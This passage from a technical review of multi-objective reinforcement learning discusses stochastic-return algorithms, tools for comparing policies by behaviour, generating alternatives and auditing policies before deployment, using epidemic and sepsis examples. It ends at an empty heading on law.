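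Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, studied why. In their task, a spaceship flies from planet A to planet B and back, choosing a direct, indirect or teleport route each way. The aim is to finish as fast as possible with at least an 88% chance of success. The best policy flies direct on the way out and indirect on the way back. The standard algorithm found this policy in one of 20 training runs.

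The algorithm goes wrong at planet B, where it chooses the direct route back because that route is fast and meets the 88% requirement from there. But a direct outward flight fails 10% of the time, and those ships never reach B. To meet the requirement overall, a ship that flew out direct has to return by the safer route. The algorithm's choice at B doesn't account for the outward failures, so it returns direct and has to take the slower indirect route out.

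Random errors in the estimates made the results less stable. When the researchers gradually reduced the learning rate to limit these errors, all 20 runs ended with the same wrong policy. Adding a penalty for failed flights then produced the right policy in all 20 runs, but when the researchers added a single state between the two planets, the algorithm learned the wrong policy again. Including statistics from all past runs also worked on the original task. The researchers report limitations for the methods they tried.

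An epidemic planner could face the same problem. If the requirement applies to the average over all executions, a policy can make a risky release in July and still meet the requirement, provided it performs well enough in executions where conditions in July are different.

### Learning the whole distribution

The most direct remedy is to learn the probability of each return instead of only the average. Chouaki and colleagues train a network to predict, for every action, the probability of each combination of future totals. To estimate ESR directly, the program adds the totals so far to each combination, applies the utility function, and averages the results, weighted by the predicted probabilities. For the coin toss, the network would predict two separate outcomes instead of a single point at 76,900 admissions.

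The network predicts combinations of outcomes across the objectives. Separate distributions for each objective would show a 50% chance of 150,000 admissions and a 50% chance of 1,000 lost contacts, but would not show that the two never occur together.

On standard benchmarks, the method learned policies as good as those of existing methods from fewer interactions with the simulator. However, the number of combinations it must handle rises steeply with the number of objectives. With 50 possible levels for each total, there are 2,500 combinations for two objectives and more than 15 billion for six. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) also models the full return for several rewards at once.

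Like the policies with a memory described earlier, an ESR policy also needs the totals so far as an input. When Kim and colleagues changed the reward for the first step in their example, the best second action changed too. Their method accounts for this dependence and can combine the two criteria. A planner could calculate hospital harm and social harm for each execution, average each separately, and then apply a second utility that prevents either average from becoming too bad. The method learns from a fixed set of past data, which would suit a planner who cannot experiment on a real population.

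Both methods require the utility function during training, though Chouaki and colleagues' method can train policies for several candidate functions at once. A planner who prefers to choose a policy from a plot could still use the predicted distributions to see, for example, how many executions of each policy would exceed hospital capacity.

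## Comparing policies by what they do

Predicting the full distribution of returns shows how much a policy's totals could vary, but two policies with the same distribution can still act differently. No preference over totals can distinguish between them, so a planner also needs a description of their behaviour. A planner could watch every policy, but this takes too long for a large front. At two minutes per execution, watching ten executions of each of 140 policies would take almost 47 hours. Several research groups have therefore built tools that summarise behaviour or pick out the policies most worth watching.

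### Flagging policies that score alike but act differently

In June 2026, Mone and colleagues published a workflow for finding pairs of policies that are close on the Pareto front but behave very differently. The analyst starts with a set of policies trained by any method, runs each policy 50 times, and records the trajectories and returns.

A neural network called an encoder then turns each trajectory into a short vector, in this case three numbers. It receives the states and actions but not the rewards, so the vector describes the policy's behaviour rather than its score. Training needs no behaviour labels. The encoder processes each trajectory twice, with different parts of the network switched off at random, and learns to produce similar vectors for the two passes and different vectors for other trajectories. The average of a policy's 50 vectors is its position in a "behaviour space",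 where policies that act alike should be close together.

The last step compares this space with the front. One measure, continuity, tests whether policies with similar scores also behave similarly:

$$C=1-\frac{P}{P_{\max}},\qquad P=\sum_{i}\ \sum_{j\in F_i\setminus Z_i}\left(r_Z(i,j)-k\right),\qquad P_{\max}=\tfrac12\,k\,N\,(2N-3k-1).$$

*N* is the number of policies. $F_i$ contains the *k* policies closest to policy *i* on the front, and $Z_i$ contains the *k* closest in behaviour. The rank $r_Z(i,j)$ is 1 if *j* is the closest policy to *i* in behaviour, 2 if second closest, and so on. The formula adds a penalty whenever one of a policy's nearest neighbours in score is not among its nearest neighbours in behaviour, and the penalty grows with that neighbour's rank. It then divides the total penalty, *P*, by its largest possible value, $P_{\max}$.

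The other measure, trustworthiness, uses the same formula with *F* and *Z* swapped, so it falls when policies that behave similarly have very different scores. Both measures equal 1 when the neighbours match perfectly and are about 0.5 when the two spaces are unrelated. Mone and colleagues use *k* = 2.

In a made-up example, six epidemic policies are evenly spaced along a front, and each one's behaviour is described only by the week in which it reopens.

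| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admissions (thousands) | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Week of reopening | 16 | 6 | 15 | 5 | 14 | 4 |

Policies 1 and 3 are the closest to policy 2 in score, but policies 4, 6 and 5 are closer to it in behaviour, so policy 3 ranks fourth and policy 1 ranks fifth. With *k* = 2, their penalties are 2 and 3. The penalties for all six policies add up to 18, which gives a continuity of 1 − 18/30 = 0.4. Trustworthiness is also 0.4. A planner who moved one step along this front could get a very different reopening date.

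These averages do not identify particular policies, so the workflow also includes a plot. The policies are ordered by starting at one end of the front and repeatedly moving to the nearest unvisited policy. Each point on the plot is a consecutive pair, with difference in score on the horizontal axis and difference in behaviour on the vertical. Pairs in the upper left are close in score but far apart in behaviour, and the analyst watches five executions of each policy in these pairs. Pairs in the lower right often mark a gap in the front.

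### Results on submarines and robots

Mone and colleagues first tried the workflow on two versions of Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine benchmark. In the left-right version, treasures lie on both sides of the starting point, so neighbouring policies on the front may go in opposite directions. In the smooth version, the treasures lie along one descending curve. They then tried the workflow on two simulated robots, a cheetah that trades speed against energy use and a one-legged hopper that trades off forward progress, jump height and energy use.

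| Task | Policies | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-right submarine | a few | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Smooth submarine | a few | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Cheetah | 80 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopper | 160 | 0.945 | 0.951 |

In the left-right game, a policy's position on the front was almost unrelated to its behaviour. The encoder did not cause this result, because a hand-made description that counted the submarine's moves gave similar values (0.57 and 0.50). For the two robots, by contrast, policies with similar scores usually behaved similarly.

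Some hopper policies were exceptions. Policies 50 and 51 are close on the front, but policy 50 lunges forward with large, abrupt movements, while policy 51 stays more upright and moves smoothly. Policy 83 jumps aggressively and often loses its balance, whereas policy 84 makes smaller movements that help it stay up. Someone choosing a policy for a real robot would want to know about such differences. The two cheetah policies that the researchers selected from the plot looked much the same to a human observer.

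A high average can still include such exceptions. Suppose two of 160 policies are neighbours in score, but each ranks last in behavioural similarity to the other. Their penalties total 314, which lowers continuity by only 0.006. A planner should therefore check the plot even when both measures are close to 1.

The choice of encoder affects the plot more than it affects the two averages. Simpler encoders gave broadly similar averages but less stable plots. Even the preferred encoder adds some noise. In the smooth game, consecutive policies should all be equally far apart in behaviour, but the measured distances ranged from 0.2 to 0.55. The distances between cheetah policies were only about 0 to 0.3, so a flagged pair there may not mean much. However, each task has its own encoder, so the scales are only roughly comparable.

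The plot also shows only consecutive pairs, which are 159 of the 12,720 possible pairs for the hopper. This is sensible with two objectives because the front is a line, but with three the front is a surface, and two policies can be close together on it without being consecutive in the ordering.

Averaging the 50 vectors can hide differences between executions, just as averaging returns can. A submarine that goes left in half its executions and right in the other half could have the same average position in behaviour space as one that always goes straight down. In an epidemic, a policy that usually reopens safely but sometimes reopens much too early could look like one that always reopens a little early. Measuring how far apart a policy's own 50 vectors are would help detect this.

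### Summarising a policy by its key moments

An earlier method sorts the whole front into groups instead of flagging pairs. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, describe each policy by the five most important situations it meets in 50 executions. The importance of a situation *s* is the difference between the best and worst available actions:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\min_a Q^\pi(s,a),$$

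where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the policy expects after taking action *a*. If tightening restrictions this week would lead to an expected return of −20 and loosening them to −80, the importance is 60. In a quiet week with values of −20 and −22, it is 2.

The method then measures the distance between each pair of policies twice, once using their average returns and once using their five situations. A clustering algorithm searches for groups that are compact and well separated on both measures. It produces several groupings, from those that mainly reflect average returns to those that mainly reflect behaviour, and the decision maker picks one. Short videos of the important situations show what the policies in each group do.

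On four benchmark tasks, the resulting sets of groupings were about as good as or better than those from a standard clustering method. Osika and colleagues looked most closely at a motorway task in which a car should drive fast, keep to the right and avoid collisions. Training produced 12 policies, all of which avoided collisions well. The researchers grouped the policies once by score and once by behaviour, and the two groupings mostly agreed no better than chance. For example, three fast policies had similar scores, but two overtook readily and the third stayed far behind the car in front.

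This differs from the robot results, where scores were a good guide to behaviour. The two studies do not show how common the mismatch between scores and behaviour is, because twelve policies are a small sample and the studies describe behaviour in different ways.

The five situations, chosen by importance, may omit the weeks in which a policy like the Belgian ones reopens too early. Importance depends on the expected return, so it excludes any effect the return doesn't count. If a policy reopens near the end of a simulation, most of the resulting admissions come after the end and aren't counted, which makes the decision look less important than it is.

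The distance between policies also depends on the order of the situations on each list. It compares the first situation on one list with the first on the other, and so on, so two policies with the same five situations in a different order count as different. Mone and colleagues add that the method works only when the expected returns for each action are available. Their encoder needs only the recorded states and actions, so it could also work with Pareto Conditioned Networks, which do not estimate those returns.

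Osika and colleagues suggest showing non-technical decision makers only one representative policy from each group. This would make the choice easier but could hide a rare fault. If one policy in a group of ten reopens too early, the representative will probably be one of the other nine.

### Finding the behaviour behind a trade-off

After choosing a policy, a planner may want to know which parts of its behaviour produce its returns. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) removes one kind of behaviour at a time from training data and measures how the returns change.

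For each preference, they run a trained policy 25 times and cut the trajectories into overlapping segments of 20 steps. An encoder turns each segment into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar segments. The researchers then train a smaller policy to imitate the full set of trajectories, plus one more policy for each cluster with that cluster's segments left out. For objective *i* and missing cluster *c*, they calculate the relative change in return, and then a score for the cluster's influence on the trade-off:

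$$\Delta R^i=\frac{R^i_{\text{all}}-R^i_{\text{without }c}}{R^i_{\text{all}}},\qquad \text{score}(c)=\left|w_1\,\Delta R^1-w_2\,\Delta R^2\right|.$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the user's preference. The score is high when removing the cluster improves one objective and worsens the other. The table shows the returns for a simulated cheetah with equal weights on speed and energy saving.

| Segments left out | What they look like | Speed return | Energy return |
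| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Cluster 0 | short, slow hops | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Cluster 1 | longer, faster strides | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Cluster 2 | longer, faster strides | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Without the short hops, the cheetah's speed return rose by 34% and its energy return fell by 15%, which gives a score of 0.24 by the formula. (The published table omits the weights for this robot and gives 0.49.) Removing cluster 2 had the opposite effect. These results fit the videos. Cluster 1 fits them less well, because its strides also looked long and fast, yet removing them made the robot faster.

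A behaviour can be important even if its score is low. In another test, a four-legged robot had to travel as far as possible in two directions, and one cluster contained fast diagonal movement. Removing that cluster reduced both returns by 13 to 14%, so the changes almost cancelled out and the score was 0.004. The researchers had to look at the separate changes and watch the robot to tell that this behaviour was useful.

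TREX explains the imitation, which is not always close to the original policy. For a simulated swimmer with equal weights, the imitation's distance return was 23% lower than the original's. The method also needs another round of training for every cluster. Rare behaviours can end up inside a larger cluster, so an early reopening that occurs in a few executions could go unnoticed. Even if it had its own cluster, TREX would measure its effect only on the scored totals, so it would look like a way to save social contacts with little loss on the other objectives.

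*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) estimates the influence of trajectories with a statistical model fitted to results from different subsets of the data. Its estimates correlated 50% better with the results of actually leaving data out than those of earlier methods did. The method is meant for selecting better training data, but the same idea could reduce the computation needed by a method like TREX.

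### Searching for alternatives on purpose

These tools describe only policies that training has already produced. If every policy near the planner's chosen point reopens too early, the tools cannot show that a better-behaved one exists, as one did in the Belgian study. Planning researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s.

Brill argued in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979) that models leave out important concerns, so the best plan may not be on the Pareto front. Brill therefore wanted planners to use optimisation to generate alternatives and stimulate ideas instead of treating its result as the answer.

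*Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, a 1982 paper by Brill, Chang and Hopkins, illustrates such a method with land-use planning. Its premise is that many solutions can be almost equal on the modelled issues but involve drastically different decisions. The method, called hop, skip and jump, first finds a good solution. It then lets the objectives get slightly worse and searches for a solution that reuses as few of the previous one's choices as possible. If the first plan puts housing in the north, the next puts as little housing there as the limits on the objectives allow. Repeating this gives a short list of substantially different plans.

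For learned policies, the same search would be

$$\max_{\pi'}\ d(\pi,\pi')\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_i^{\pi'}\ge V_i^{\pi}-\epsilon_i\ \text{ for every objective } i,$$

where *d* measures the difference in behaviour and each $\epsilon_i$ is the loss the planner will tolerate on one objective. Plans A and B from the earlier six-week example have the same totals, but if *d* adds up the weekly differences in restriction level, they are 8 apart. A planner who had been offered plan B could therefore find plan A without giving up anything on either objective.

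*Generating alternative solutions for dynamic programming models of water resources problems* (Hopkins, Brill and Wong, 1981) extended the approach to dynamic programming, which optimises sequences of decisions. Dynamic programming is close to reinforcement learning, which also solves such problems but usually without an exact model.

Recent work on energy systems is more systematic. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) points out that the cost difference between two solutions is often much smaller than the uncertainty in the costs, so choosing the nominally cheaper solution is somewhat arbitrary. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) maps all designs that cost at most 10% more than the cheapest and can then generate many alternatives within seconds. *ORACLE* (2025) presents a method that is guaranteed to cover the full range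 of near-optimal designs, up to a chosen tolerance, and reports that older search methods rarely offer this guarantee.

Mapping designs this way requires the problem to be convex, so that any blend of two near-optimal designs is also near-optimal. Epidemic policies do not have this property. Averaging the weekly restrictions of two plans that each lead to 210 admissions could produce a plan with many more or many fewer, because infections grow exponentially. Finding alternative epidemic policies would probably require training and simulating each one, and some could still be missed.

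Quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary algorithms, looks for varied behaviour during training. In its best-known form, the designer chooses some features of behaviour and divides their possible values into cells, and the algorithm keeps the best solution found in each. For an epidemic, the features could be the week of first reopening and whether infections are rising or falling in the last week. Seventeen weeks and two trends would give 34 cells, and the planner could compare the best policy that ends with falling infections to the best one that ends with rising infections. A multi-objective version keeps a separate front in each cell.

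This would have been very useful in the Belgian study, but only if someone had thought of the right features. If the cells described only which settings stay open, policies that reopen at different times would compete for the same cell. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) makes the related criticism that near-optimal searches do not by themselves ensure that the alternatives reflect what stakeholders care about. It combines the search with a structured analysis of their values.

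### Why a difference is not a judgement

None of these tools can show which of two behaviours is acceptable. For example, Osika and colleagues suggest that the way the cautious car overtakes on the motorway could be dangerous on a real road, but a passenger might prefer that car to the two more aggressive ones. Mone and colleagues deliberately leave this judgement to the analyst because it depends on what the people affected want.

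The paper's example is a submarine in a conflict zone where the left side of the map is off limits. The designers did not know this, so no objective covers it. The workflow would flag two policies that score nearly the same but go in opposite directions. A reviewer who knew about the restriction could reject the one that goes left and add the missing objective, but anyone else would see two equally good routes.

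The tools also cannot detect a fault that every policy shares. If all 140 policies in a collection lift restrictions in the last three weeks, that behaviour does not distinguish any of them. Continuity could be 1, with no flagged pairs, even though every policy ends in a new wave. Adding a deliberately cautious policy or the government's actual measures to the collection would provide a contrast.

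### Whether people choose better

A person has to make the judgement, so the tools are worth using only if they help people judge well. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* reports the best available experiment on this. A robot had to deliver a package while limiting travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. Each participant received a price for each of these and had to say whether the robot's proposed route was the best one at those prices.

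All participants saw the route on a map and its three totals. Half also saw one to three alternative routes, with an explanation of what each would gain and lose. The analysis covered 297 answers from 99 people. Seeing the alternatives multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8, so someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right 79% of the time. Seeing them also raised confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

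People were less likely to be right when the robot's priorities differed from their own, but they were no less confident. This is worrying for anyone who relies on a reviewer to notice a bad policy. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) similarly found that when people tried to work out an agent's goal from explanations of its behaviour, their average confidence correlated only very weakly with their accuracy.

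The delivery experiment supports showing alternatives, but it does not test whether seeing behaviour helps, because both groups saw the route. The correct answer also depended only on the totals and prices. For example, a participant who noticed that a route passed through an operating theatre would have gained nothing by objecting unless the intrusion score already included that.

*MGA* (Brill, Flach and colleagues, 1990) reports experiments suggesting that people working with a model make better decisions when they see a few options that differ from one another than when they see a set of similar ones. Five neighbouring points on a front may therefore be less useful to a planner than a few that differ more.

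In other studies, people compare trajectories to train a policy. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts compared behaviours in pairs or in larger groups, with 21 minutes for each method. The group method produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would happen by chance about 17% of the time, and the paper does not claim statistical significance.

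*CRED* (2026) had 25 people choose between pairs of robot trajectories drawn as arrows on a picture of the scene, and asked how easy the choice was. The researchers chose the preferred behaviour in advance, such as not carrying things over electronics. This let them check whether a robot learned the preference correctly, but participants did not have to work out themselves what was wrong with a trajectory.

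Some tests of choosing from a front involve no people. *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025) develops a method in which the user repeatedly picks a favourite policy and training then concentrates on improving it. The user was simulated by a formula that always applied an exact preference to the policies' totals, so it could never reject a policy for its behaviour. Osika and colleagues left user studies to future work, and Mone and colleagues watched the videos themselves.

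A more direct experiment would give health officials pairs of epidemic policies with nearly equal totals, where one policy in each pair reopens too early. One group would see only the totals, a second would also see weekly restrictions and infections, and a third would see a flagged comparison of the two policies. Comparing how many officials in each group chose the early reopening would show how much the extra information helped.

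## Auditing a policy before deployment

Comparing policies is only one part of an audit, which needs several kinds of test because each misses faults that another can detect.

Suppose an auditor receives a policy like the Belgian ones that reopened too early. Over 17 weeks, it leads to 10,000 hospital admissions and 800 lost contacts per person, exactly as the planner asked. In this invented example, new infections halve every week under strict limits and double every week without them, and 2% of people who catch the virus go to hospital two weeks later.

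| Week | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits | strict | strict | strict | none | none | none | none |
| New infections | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| New admissions | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

The planner has seen only the totals. The auditor can run seven tests.

| Test | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
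| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written requirements | domain experts, before any results | known kinds of bad behaviour | failures nobody foresaw |
| Unscored quantities | other variables in the simulator | harm outside the objectives | anything the simulator leaves out |
| Longer run | a simulator that is valid past the end date | delayed harm | harm in a future nobody simulated |
| Repeated executions | a simulator with chance | bad outcomes from bad luck | errors in the simulator |
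| Changed parameters | other plausible models | reliance on one forecast | errors that all the models share |
| Similar-scoring alternatives | other policies | avoidable faults | faults that every policy shares |
| Expert review | trajectories and reviewers' time | behaviour that no rule covers | rare or unfamiliar faults |

### Writing requirements first

Experts should write the requirements before they see any results, so that a good score cannot influence what they require. The German epidemic study shows how this might work. In April 2020, Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, recommended loosening the lockdown in small steps, provided that new infections stayed low, hospitals had room and precautions such as masks stayed in place. Köhler and colleagues based their simple rules for easing the lockdown on this advice. The cautious rule removes one-fourteenth of the lockdown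 at each step, and only if infections have been falling for 14 days and intensive care has enough free beds.

The example policy meets the first condition because infections were falling in weeks 12 and 13. It probably meets the second too, because there were so few admissions. It fails only on the size of the step, because it lifts the whole lockdown in one week.

The academy advised keeping infections low, but the rule requires only that they fall. A rule that allowed reopening only below 250 new infections a week would have caught the fault directly, while a limit of 1,000 would not. The experts therefore have to agree on the specific limit as well as the general principle.

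Requirements can also be probabilistic. Mannion, Heintz and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI* (2021), suggest defining important occurrences as events and keeping the probability of harmful ones below a threshold. For instance, the planner could require that no more than 1% of executions end restrictions while there are more than 250 new infections a week.

### Other scores and a later end date

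Scoring the policy on infections exposes the problem, as it did in the Belgian study. Admissions are the same in weeks 13 and 17, but new infections are 16 times as high in week 17. An auditor who does not know in advance which quantity matters can plot everything the simulator records.

The auditor can run the simulation past week 17 to see what the rise would lead to. The policy was trained to act for only 17 weeks, so the auditor has to choose the restrictions for the weeks that follow. If there are no restrictions for another eight weeks, 20,400 more people go to hospital, twice the number counted in the original score. If strict limits return immediately, about 400 more people do.

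To compare policies fairly, the auditor should simulate the same continuation for each. If that continuation is eight open weeks, a policy that had kept strict limits until week 17 would lead to only about 80 more admissions, although its infections would also be doubling by the end. A terminal cost could account for some of this harm during training, but the auditor should still run the longer simulation to check that it worked.

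### Repeating executions

When chance matters, the auditor needs enough executions to see the rare failures. If a policy behaves badly in a share *p* of executions, the number of runs *n* that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

If a policy fails in 1% of executions, an audit needs 299 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The 2024 Belgian check on returns used ten runs per policy, which was enough to estimate the average but would miss a failure that occurs in 5% of executions about 60% of the time.

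The auditor must also decide what counts as the worst execution. Sorting by total admissions would probably rank runs that had bad luck early in the epidemic first, while sorting by new infections in the last week would rank the runs with the largest late waves first.

### Changing the model

All of these tests could give the wrong answer if the simulator is wrong. Köhler and colleagues tested this by refitting their German model with one changed assumption, the range allowed for the long-run share of infections that testing confirms. They widened the original range of 30–45% to 30–60% for model A and narrowed it to 30–40% for model B. Both new models also fitted the past data well, but the virus spread faster in A and more slowly in B.

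When the 100-week plan that was best for the original model was then applied unchanged to the other two, deaths rose significantly in model A and fell in model B. A government could not have known from the past data which outcome to expect.

Next, they recalculated the plan every week from the latest measurements, still using the original model. They also raised the limit on total social cost when the forecast need for intensive care exceeded 90% of capacity, and lowered it when the need stayed below 10%. In model A, these changes led to far fewer deaths than the fixed plan. In model B, they led to almost the same number of deaths at a lower social cost.

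Part of the improvement in model A came from the larger budget. A fixed plan with the same budget resulted in a similar number of deaths by week 100, although it left many more people critically ill. The benefit of feedback is clearer in model B, where a fixed plan limited to the smaller budget greatly increased deaths.

Feedback also depends on accurate measurements. In another test, the researchers gave the planner figures that underestimated infections. One version treated the figures as accurate, while a cautious version planned for the worst case within a range of errors. In model A, the first version took 140 days to detect that the epidemic was worse than expected, and ended with twice as many deaths as the cautious version. In model B, the cautious version was stricter than necessary at first but still had 33% fewer deaths. In both models, the two versions' total social costs differed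 by less than the social cost of one week of lockdown.

The Belgian policies receive the state of the epidemic every week, so they can respond to feedback too. But they learned their responses from one model, and an auditor should check whether those responses still make sense in other models. Suppose infections in the example multiply by 2.5 instead of 2 each week without limits, and the policy still reopens in week 14. Infections in the last four weeks would total about 31,700 instead of 15,000, but admissions before the end would increase by only 28. An auditor who varied the parameters and looked only at the score would conclude that the policy was robust.

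The auditor can then look for alternatives with similar scores. If another policy results in 10,040 admissions and 805 lost contacts but keeps infections falling until week 17, the early reopening is avoidable and hard to justify.

### Searching for failures automatically

Most random tests cover ordinary situations. If a policy fails in 1% of the situations it might face, 50 random tests have only about a 40% chance of finding a failure. An automated search uses the results so far to choose the next test. For the epidemic policy, it could vary the initial number of infections, the speed of spread and how well people follow the rules, then concentrate on settings that produce large late waves.

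*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines many easily run tests on a stand-in system with a few on the system being assessed. The method learns to correct the stand-in's predictions and looks for failures that are both likely and different from one another. It found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods in driving, robot manipulation and four-legged robot control. Such searches can handle large systems because they need only the results of test runs, but they cannot prove that no failures remain.

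The number of failures can also be misleading. *DreamTest* (2026) therefore aims to count distinct failure behaviours, so that small variations on one failure are not counted separately. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), adaptive methods with a budget of 50 tests achieved 66–86% of the best possible result, compared with about 24% for random or uniform testing. But the methods used fixed rules to score impact, so they could not measure how serious a new kind of failure was. In the epidemic case, a search that scored impact by admissions before week 17 would miss the late wave however many tests it ran.

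### Checking every possible path

Formal checking calculates the exact probability of a behaviour instead of estimating it from runs. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies it to a policy for a sepsis benchmark with 717 states and 25 possible treatments. The COOL-MC tool starts at the initial state, looks up the policy's action, and records every state that could follow. It repeats this until it has covered every state the policy can reach. A model checker then calculates the probabilities.

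The learned policy achieved a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve in this benchmark. The tool also calculated that, under this policy, about 21.6% of patients would survive without ever receiving either treatment, and more than half would receive the maximum dose of fluids at some point.

When Gross removed the policy's inputs one at a time, removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours had the largest effect. A separate measure ranked this input first in 93.4% of states. The policy may therefore have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This did no harm in the benchmark, where survival was already optimal, but it could matter with real patients who differ from those in the model.

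The checker can express rules about the order of events. For the epidemic policy, an auditor could ask for

$$P_{=?}\left[\neg\,\text{low}\ \ \mathcal{U}\ \ (\text{lifted}\wedge\neg\,\text{low})\right].$$

This is the probability that infections have never been low by the time the policy lifts restrictions. $\mathcal{U}$ means "until" and ¬ means "not". If "low" means fewer than 250 new infections a week and infections never fell below that before week 14, the probability for the example policy is 1.

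To check a deadline, such as "tighten within two weeks of a rise", the state must include a time counter. Adding a 17-week counter to the sepsis benchmark would give at most 12,189 states, which is manageable. The Belgian epidemic is much harder to check, because even recording only the number of infectious people in each of its ten age groups, rounded to ten levels, would give 10 billion possible states. COOL-MC also requires a fixed list of actions, but the Belgian policies choose contact levels from a continuous range.

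An auditor can check timed rules on simulated trajectories without access to the policy's internals, but the check covers only the sampled runs. *ROVER* (2025) addresses temporal verification for black-box robot policies.

### Estimating a score from past records

Doctors cannot try an untested sepsis policy on patients just to measure its return, and they may not trust any simulator enough to use it instead. Off-policy evaluation estimates the return from the records of patients who received other treatment. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have recommended:

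$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n G_n,\qquad w_n=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

$G_n$ is the return for patient *n*, π is the new policy and $\pi_b$ is the doctors' policy. If the new policy always recommends one particular dose in each state, a patient's weight in the estimate drops to zero as soon as a doctor gives a different dose. If doctors agree with the policy 60% of the time at each step, only about one patient in 770 would match it for all 13 steps.

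Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found this problem in real sepsis records. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

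Small samples can make absurd policies look good. One estimator gave the highest score to a policy of never treating anyone, because the only patients whose treatment matched it had received neither fluids nor vasopressors and were less ill to begin with. Another type of estimate, based on a model of the patients, gave the learned policy a value of about 70, although a value of 50 would mean that every patient survived a stay of average length.

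The same researchers drew on this experience in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which gives readers three questions to ask. Did the algorithm have all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions? How many patients really contributed to the estimate? Will the policy behave as intended in future? They advise using such records mainly to refine existing practice, because estimates are most reliable for policies close to what doctors already do.

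Evaluating a policy from recorded data remains difficult even with newer methods. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) compared policies on the records of 500 patients using two estimators. One estimator gave a negative value to a policy that chose treatments at random, and the other gave it a positive value. One language-model policy did better than the doctors under both estimators, but the effective sample size was small for every policy that departed from the doctors' estimated behaviour.

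*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) tests how a policy's estimated value changes if the real environment differs from the one in the data. In a simulated sepsis task, the estimate fell from 0.532 with no allowance for such differences to 0.338 with the largest allowance tested. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) limits some policies to the treatments that doctors most often choose in similar cases. Allowing fewer treatments makes the estimates less variable but rules out more potential improvements.

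Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends reporting results from at least two kinds of estimator, along with the effective sample size and the share of decisions with little support in the data. Researchers should report disagreement between estimators as a result. Agreement is only weakly reassuring, since the estimators may share a false assumption. According to the survey *Beyond Prediction* (2025), studies still evaluate policies inconsistently and have no standard benchmark.

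Even a perfect estimate of the return would not reveal swings in dose. For lockdowns, there is also very little data. If each regional government had a 50% chance of agreeing with the example policy each week, only one region in 131,072 would have matched all 17 weekly decisions.

### Who reviews the trajectories

Experts can recognise mistakes that a score does not reveal. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little sense to a doctor. Doctors had nearly always treated such patients aggressively, and many had died, so the algorithm estimated that a rarely tried treatment might work better.

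An epidemiologist shown the weekly infections would probably notice the example policy's late wave just as quickly. But epidemiologists alone should not decide whether a month of freedom is worth the risk, because hospital staff, parents and business owners bear different burdens and an elected government has to answer for the decision. Zhao recommends recording who chose the objectives, whose outcomes count and which safety rules nobody may break.

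Mannion and colleagues discuss asking people to compare pairs of outcomes, a method that one study used to model experts' preferences for a traffic problem with 11 objectives. They also warn that values can change quickly in an emergency such as the COVID-19 pandemic. A judgement may be out of date within months, so reviewers should see the policy again if circumstances have changed.

Reviewers can miss rare failures because they have too little time. If 1% of executions go wrong and reviewers watch 20 chosen at random, they have an 18% chance of seeing at least one failure. They may also trust a computer's recommendation too readily, which Zhao lists as a source of harm even when the model is accurate. Explanations do not necessarily help, because a plausible explanation after the fact may not be the real reason for the policy's choice.

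An auditor can partly measure how well reviewers catch faults by adding trajectories with deliberate faults to the set they review. If reviewers spot 14 of 20 planted early reopenings, they will probably miss some real ones too.

### What the law requires

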